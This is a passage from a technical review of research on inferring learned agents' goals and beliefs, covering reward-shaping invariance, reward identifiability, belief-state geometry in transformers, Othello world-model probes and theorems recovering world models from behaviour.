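The probe's success at recovering the direction of the force may be weaker evidence than it seems that the transformer uses force. Force is proportional to acceleration here, and we can estimate acceleration by adding the next and previous positions, subtracting twice the current one, and dividing by the square of the time step. For a circular orbit of radius 1 in Liu and colleagues' units, with their time step of 0.2, this gives 0.997 instead of the correct value of 1. A transformer that predicts the next position well and keeps its two inputs readable will therefore pass a linear probe for the components of the force, whether or not it used force to make the prediction.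 The magnitude of the force, which they also probed for, is better evidence because it isn't a linear function of the three positions.

The two models also differ less than their names suggest, because the Newtonian and Keplerian variables are two coordinate systems for the same state. If we know the Sun's mass, a planet's position and velocity determine its ellipse, its place on the ellipse and its direction of travel, and these in turn determine its position and velocity. The R² values show which set of variables is easier to read with a linear formula.

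Liu and colleagues speculate that the Newtonian model would predict better in situations unlike its training data. If something knocks a planet onto a new ellipse halfway through the sequence, a transformer with a context of 100 positions may fit one ellipse to points from both orbits. A transformer with a context of only two positions will soon have two from the new orbit, and can then predict the rest as usual. But those two positions determine the new ellipse as well as the force, so the transformer would recover whether it computed the ellipse or the force.

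## Evidence about the beliefs and goals of learned agents

Researchers studying orbit models could compare them with the true positions of the planets. Nobody has a similar record of an agent's goals or beliefs, so researchers infer them from its behaviour or look for them in its internal variables. Different goals or beliefs often fit the same evidence, and for some idealised agents researchers have proved exactly which ones do.

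### Rewards that produce the same behaviour

In reinforcement learning, an agent in a state s takes an action a, moves to a new state s′ and receives a reward. Training adjusts its policy, the rule that picks its actions, to increase the total reward. In this total, a reward t steps away is multiplied by γᵗ, where the discount γ is between 0 and 1. The value V(s) is the total the agent can expect from s onwards, and the action value Q(s, a) is the same total if its first action is a.

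Engineers often add extra rewards to guide an agent towards its goal. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, studied additions of the form γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), where the "potential" Φ can be any function of the state. Along a path s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, these additions come to

γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀) + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The intermediate terms cancel and the last term shrinks to zero as the path gets longer, leaving only −Φ(s₀). The addition therefore turns V(s) into V(s) − Φ(s) and Q(s, a) into Q(s, a) − Φ(s). Every action in a state loses the same amount, so the best action stays the same.

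Suppose an analyst finds a neuron whose activation equals the value of the agent's current state. Its activation is 10 in state A and 4 in state B. If the engineers had shaped the reward with a potential of 9 in A and 0 in B, an agent with the same policy would have a neuron whose activation is 1 in A and 4 in B, reversing the ranking of the two states. But the difference in value between two actions in the same state would not change. If two actions in A were originally worth 10 and 7, they would be worth 1 and −2 with the potential, and the difference would still be 3.

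The second agent does not prefer B, even though its neuron reads higher there. Suppose both agents start in a third state with potential 0, from which they can move to A or B, and γ is 0.9. The first agent gets no reward for the move itself, so going to A is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9 and going to B is worth 3.6. The second agent gets a bonus of 0.9 × 9 = 8.1 for moving to A, plus the discounted value of being there, 0.9 × 1 = 0.9, so going to A is also worth 9 to it. Its neuron reads low in A because the agent has already received most of the reward for getting there.

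*Calculus on MDPs* (2022) compares this freedom to gauge freedom in physics. With no discounting, the additions sum to zero around any loop of states, as the changes to the vector potential do around the coil. According to the paper, Ng and colleagues also showed that no other addition to the reward preserves the optimal policies under every set of transition probabilities.

Even someone who watches the whole of training may be unable to tell the two cases apart. Suppose one learner receives the shaped reward and starts with action values of zero, while another receives the plain reward and starts with action values equal to Φ(s). A standard update rule moves Q(s, a) towards the reward plus γ times the best action value in the next state. Given the same experience, both learners change their action values by the same amounts at every step. If their choices depend only on differences between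 action values, they behave identically throughout, although their stored values always differ by Φ(s).

### How much ambiguity is left?

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) shows which changes to the reward each kind of evidence cannot rule out. It assumes unlimited data and a known environment with finitely many states.

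| What we know exactly | Changes to the reward that remain possible |
|---|---|
| Action values | Redistribution among an action's possible outcomes |
| Choice probabilities of an agent that favours better actions by a known formula | Redistribution; potential shaping |
| Every optimal action in every state | Anything that keeps exactly those actions optimal |
| Noisy comparisons of all possible stretches of behaviour, with a known noise formula | Changes to the rewards for impossible transitions |

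As the last row shows, noisy comparisons reveal more than perfect ones, because the frequency of mistakes shows how far apart two options are, not only which is better.

"Redistribution" means changing the rewards for an action's possible outcomes while keeping their average the same. If pressing a button leads to a red room or a blue room with equal probability, rewards of 10 for red and 0 for blue give the same action value as rewards of 5 for each. If the button is then changed to always lead to the red room, pressing it is worth 10 under the first reward and 5 under the second. Skalse and colleagues prove that wherever the transition probabilities change, a reward that fitted the old environment perfectly can imply any average reward in the new one. This holds only if rewards can vary with the outcome, because rewards that depend only on the state and action can't be redistributed.

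The first two rows suggest that an analyst with access to a network could learn more about its reward than someone who only watches it, since exact action values rule out shaping. But the analyst must first show that some internal variables are the action values rather than the action values minus a function of the state. The agent's choices can't settle this, because they fit both descriptions. Facts about how the network was trained sometimes help. If engineers trained one output to predict the total reward and logged the rewards they gave, that output has a definite zero and scale. Many policy networks have no such output. They produce one score per action and convert the scores to probabilities. Adding the same constant to every score doesn't change the probabilities, so only the differences between scores affect what the agent does.

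"In this state, the agent favours the left door over the right" is a safer claim to base on a policy network than "the agent values this state at 10". To infer the agent's goal from the first claim, the analyst must still make assumptions about how the agent chooses actions and what it expects them to cause.

### Belief states

Researchers often model beliefs as the probabilities an agent assigns to things it can't observe. The usual test case is a hidden Markov model (HMM), which emits a token at each step and moves between hidden states, both with fixed probabilities. *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a process that endlessly repeats a 0, a 1 and a random bit. It has three hidden states, one for each position in the cycle.

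An observer who joins at an unknown moment gives each state a probability of 1/3. Suppose the first token is 0. It was either the fixed 0 (probability 1/3) or a random bit that came out as 0 (probability 1/6). The fixed 0 is twice as likely, so the observer now gives probability 2/3 to "the fixed 1 is next" and 1/3 to "the fixed 0 is next". This distribution over hidden states is the observer's belief state.

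Two belief states can assign the same probabilities to the next token but different probabilities to later ones. After seeing 0 and then 1, the observer knows that the next token is a random bit. After seeing 1 and then 0, the observer considers the fixed 0 and the fixed 1 equally likely to come next. Both beliefs give even odds on the next token, but the token after that is certain to be 0 in the first case and has a 3/4 chance of being 1 in the second.

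The data don't determine the hidden states. A fair coin needs only one state, but a model with an added hidden switch that flips after every toss without affecting the coin produces the same sequences. Models without useless parts can differ too. If η is the row of belief probabilities, T_x is the matrix for token x, and **1** is a column of ones, the probability that the next two tokens are x and y is ηT_xT_y**1**. For any invertible matrix M, replacing η with ηM, each T_x with M⁻¹T_xM and **1** with M⁻¹**1** leaves every such probability unchanged. This is the similarity transformation from the mass on a spring. The new "beliefs" may include negative numbers, but *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) works with this wider class of generalised HMMs, whose states can be any vectors.

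These changes do not affect the probabilities of all future sequences. Shai and colleagues therefore treat those probabilities as the canonical description of a process, and expect a well-trained network to represent two histories differently if they give different probabilities for future sequences.

### Belief geometry in transformers

Shai and colleagues trained a small transformer on Mess3, a process with three hidden states and three tokens. The process's belief states form a fractal pattern inside a triangle whose corners represent certainty about one hidden state. A linear map from the 64-dimensional residual stream reproduced the pattern, even on the 80% of inputs not used to fit the map. When they shuffled the belief states among the inputs, the fitted map's outputs collapsed to the centre of the triangle.

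The result shows that the network's activations contain the belief state up to a linear map. It gives no special status to the corners of the belief simplex. An equivalent generalised HMM with the same number of states has belief vectors that are a linear function of the original ones, so the same activations would fit either set equally well.

A second process emits two random bits and then a third that is 1 if they differ. It has 36 belief states, many with the same prediction for the next token. No single layer contained the full pattern of belief states in linear form, but all the layers together did. Distances between the network's representations closely followed distances between belief states (R² = 0.95), and followed differences in next-token predictions much less closely (R² = 0.31). The network had kept distinctions that mattered only for later tokens. The task doesn't require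 a linear representation of the belief states, since Shai and colleagues cite a transformer, with weights chosen by hand by Rick Goldstein, that solves it perfectly without one.

*Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (Balcells, Lee and colleagues, 2026) looked for belief states in six open language models that had not been trained on hidden Markov models (HMMs). Each prompt contained 20,000 letters from one of 40 HMMs, and the language models learned to predict the sequence as they processed it. Linear probes recovered the belief states with a peak R² of 0.83 to 0.99.

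Some of that accuracy probably comes from a general record of recent text that language models keep, since a linear map can turn some of that record into beliefs. Probes for the beliefs that recent letters would imply also did surprisingly well on activations from sequences with no memory, or with memory of only one letter, in three of the four families of HMM. The probes usually did better still on real sequences, by a margin that varied roughly as the theory predicts.

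Balcells and colleagues also overwrote the belief state at the last ten positions. In the later layers, this changed the models' predictions to those the new belief implies, while inserting a random belief didn't produce the target predictions. But next-token probabilities are a linear function of the belief state, so the edit changed both. Balcells and colleagues leave open whether the rest of the belief, which doesn't determine the next-token probabilities, affects later predictions. For Mess3, the belief state is also a linear function of the next-token probabilities, so no linear probe can tell which of the two a model represents. There may be nothing further to find out in that case, since the two are the same variable in different coordinates.

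### One belief or several?

Suppose two agents interact, and an observer gives probability 0.9 to the first being in its "friendly" state and, independently, 0.8 to the second. The observer can store these two numbers, or the joint probabilities of the four combinations, which are 0.72, 0.18, 0.08 and 0.02. Each version can be calculated from the other, but the joint probabilities are products, so they aren't a linear function of the two numbers. A linear probe can therefore help show which version a network uses.

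In *Beliefs in feedback*, Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues (2026) trained transformers on the joint behaviour of simulated agents that respond to one another. With three agents passing messages in a ring, a joint belief about all the agents can need up to 728 dimensions, compared with 24 for separate beliefs about each. The principal components of the activations matched the separate beliefs almost exactly. In a system of two agents, overwriting the belief about one agent moved the prediction about 98% of the way to the one the new belief implies.

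The same paper proves that any joint process can be written as agents in feedback. Describing a network's training data as two interacting agents is therefore no evidence of how many agents there are. The separate subspaces and the saving in dimensions are better evidence about the network, but Ehrlich and colleagues note that a process may split into parts in several ways, and they don't know which split a transformer will tend to learn. The split also depends on what the observer sees. In another experiment, hiding one agent's actions raised the number of dimensions that an ideal observer needs from 8 to about 22, because the beliefs about the two agents no longer separated.

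### Othello

Belief states are especially simple in a board game, where the position on the board determines which moves are legal from then on. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a transformer on lists of moves from 20 million random games of Othello, in which players flip each other's discs by surrounding them. The network never saw a board, yet only 0.01% of its top predictions were illegal moves. They trained probes on the network to tell whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes were wrong at least 20% of the time at every layer, while the best nonlinear probes were wrong 1.7% of the time. The researchers concluded that the network represented the board nonlinearly.

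Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, probed the same network with different labels, classifying each disc as belonging to the player about to move ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours"). The accuracy of linear probes rose from about 75% to over 99%.

Suppose a network stores two values along separate axes: m, which is 1 for "mine" and −1 for "yours", and t, which is 1 if Black is about to move and −1 if White is. A disc is black when m × t = 1, so the black discs are at (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and the white discs are at (1, −1) and (−1, 1). No straight line separates the two colours. If the network stored colour and turn instead, "mine" and "yours" would look nonlinear. The claim that the board representation was nonlinear therefore depended on the chosen labels as well as the network.

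Being able to control the network doesn't show which labels are better. Li and colleagues changed a disc's colour by adjusting the activations until the nonlinear probe's output changed, while Nanda and colleagues added a fixed vector, as in steering. The edited networks made an average of 0.12 and 0.10 errors, respectively, in predicting the legal moves on the altered board, compared with 2.72 without an edit.

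Another reason to prefer "mine" and "yours" is that the rules about legal moves need only this distinction, as *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) points out. Nanda and colleagues also found evidence in how the network computes the board. Some attention heads attend only to one player's moves, switching between odd and even positions as the turn changes.

Probe accuracy needs a baseline because the list of moves already shows which squares are occupied. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) compares the real board with one on which no disc ever flips, to isolate what the network must have computed about flips. It finds the strongest support for a board model when the probe uses the relative labels. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven kinds of language model on Othello and found that they learned very similar board features.

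The board model has gaps, though. Nanda and colleagues found that, late in the game, the network often computed the legal moves correctly in an earlier layer than the complete board, so it seems to find some legal moves without working out every square. *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (2026) cites evidence that the board model is fragile when different boards have the same legal moves. The difference between such boards affects only later predictions, as with the two beliefs that give even odds on the next bit. The paper argues that the network tracks these differences partly because it prepares information for later moves and partly because the same circuits serve several purposes.

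### World models recovered from behaviour

Some theorems show how to recover a model of the environment without looking inside the agent. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) consider an agent that accepts goals as instructions, such as "reach this state, then take that action". Their "world model" is the probability P of each next state, given the current state and action.

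Suppose a button opens a door with probability 0.3. We ask the agent to press it 100 times and to commit in advance either to "at most k openings" or to "more than k". A competent agent will switch from the second to the first when k passes about 30, and this reveals the probability. The general proof also uses choices between two incompatible goals. If the agent can handle sequences of n sub-goals, and its chance of success is always at least 1 − δ times the best possible, the error in the recovered probability is at most

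√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

For P = 0.3 and δ = 0.1, this is about 0.07 for 101 sub-goals and 0.007 for 10,001. The proof assumes that the environment is finite and unchanging, that the agent observes it completely and can reach any state from any other, and that the agent doesn't choose at random. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) relaxes some of these assumptions. The result also depends on the depth of the goals. Richens and colleagues prove that even a perfect agent's behaviour reveals nothing about the probabilities if the agent pursues only goals for the next step.

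An earlier theorem, from *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024), concerns an agent that makes a single decision, such as a diagnosis, which doesn't affect the environment. Someone changes the environment's variables, separately and in random mixtures, and the agent makes the best decision after each change. If we know what the agent is trying to maximise, the points at which its decision switches determine the causal graph and the probabilities of all the variables that affect its success, except in finely tuned cases. If the agent is slightly worse than optimal, its decisions determine them approximately.

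Both theorems depend on variables that the experimenter chose. The causal theorem starts with a list of variables that someone can change one at a time, and the other starts with a list of states that can appear in goals. As in the earlier example of X, Y and D, a different list would require different experiments. The theorem recovers the relations among the variables on the list but gives no reason to prefer that list.

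A more common objection is that the theorems don't show how the agent represents the world. The procedure uses only the agent's policy, so it gives the same result for any two agents with the same policy, whatever their internals. An enormous table listing the right action for every history and goal would satisfy the theorems' assumptions, and the procedure would extract the same probabilities from it as from a network that chose the same actions by planning.

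Richens and colleagues claim only that the policy contains the information, and their argument for this is stronger than a successful probe or alignment map. A trained map can itself learn the task, as the maps on untrained language models did. Richens and colleagues' procedure for extracting probabilities involves no training and is the same for every agent and environment, so any accurate probabilities it produces must have been in the policy. Other evidence would be needed to show that the agent has a variable for the door, or that it uses one when deciding whether to press the button.

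### Variables that an agent's actions pick out

An agent's own actions might provide a less arbitrary list of variables. *Symmetry-Based Disentangled Representation Learning requires Interaction with Environments* (2019) begins with a limit on what passive observation can reveal. Suppose an object changes colour each time the agent presses a button. The order is red, green, blue in one world and red, blue, green in another. Both worlds can produce the same collection of still pictures, so an observer can tell them apart only by seeing the colour before and after a press.

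The paper's main example is an agent that moves left, right, up and down on a square whose opposite edges join. Two numbers are enough to record its position, but four are needed if every action has to be a linear operation on the representation. Two of the four give a point on a circle for the horizontal position, and the other two give a point on a second circle for the vertical position. Moving right then rotates the first circle and leaves the second unchanged. A network trained on transitions learned this representation.

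The choice is still not unique. Without the requirement that each action change only one pair of numbers, the network learned a representation that still made every action linear but mixed the two directions. Even with the requirement, the starting point on each circle is arbitrary, as are the axes within each plane of a rotary attention head. The result also depends on the agent's controls. If its buttons moved it diagonally, the same method would favour position along the two diagonals over horizontal and vertical position.

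As with von Kügelgen and colleagues' theorem, that dependence may be reasonable, since the variables an agent can change separately are useful to it when it plans. But this doesn't show that a particular trained agent stores those variables, because an agent could also act well using a mixture of them.

### Same behaviour, different internals

When two agents are said to choose the same actions everywhere, this usually means in every situation that someone has tested. Differences between their internals may still matter, because they could lead to different actions in other situations.

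The button in the earlier example leads to a red or a blue room with equal probability. One agent plans with stored rewards of 10 for red and 0 for blue, and another with 5 for each. Both value a press at 5, so they prefer a safe option worth 7. Then the button changes so that it always leads to the red room, and both agents learn this. The first now presses the button, while the second still takes the safe option. An analyst could not have predicted this difference from any record of their earlier choices, but could predict it from their stored rewards if the analyst knew how the planning step uses them. Geiger and colleagues judge explanations by their success on new cases like this one.

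Further training can also make agents that behave identically start to behave differently. Suppose the agents whose value neurons read 10 for A and 4 for B, and 1 for A and 4 for B, each choose a move by adding its immediate reward to 0.9 times the value of the next state. Both go to A. The engineers then remove the shaping bonus and continue training both agents on the plain reward. For the first agent, moving to A is still worth 9, so it keeps going there. For the second, moving to A is now worth 0.9 and moving to B is worth 3.6, so it goes to B until exploration has raised its estimate for A. The second agent's readings were a poor guide to which state it preferred before the change, but together with the removal of the bonus they predict the switch.
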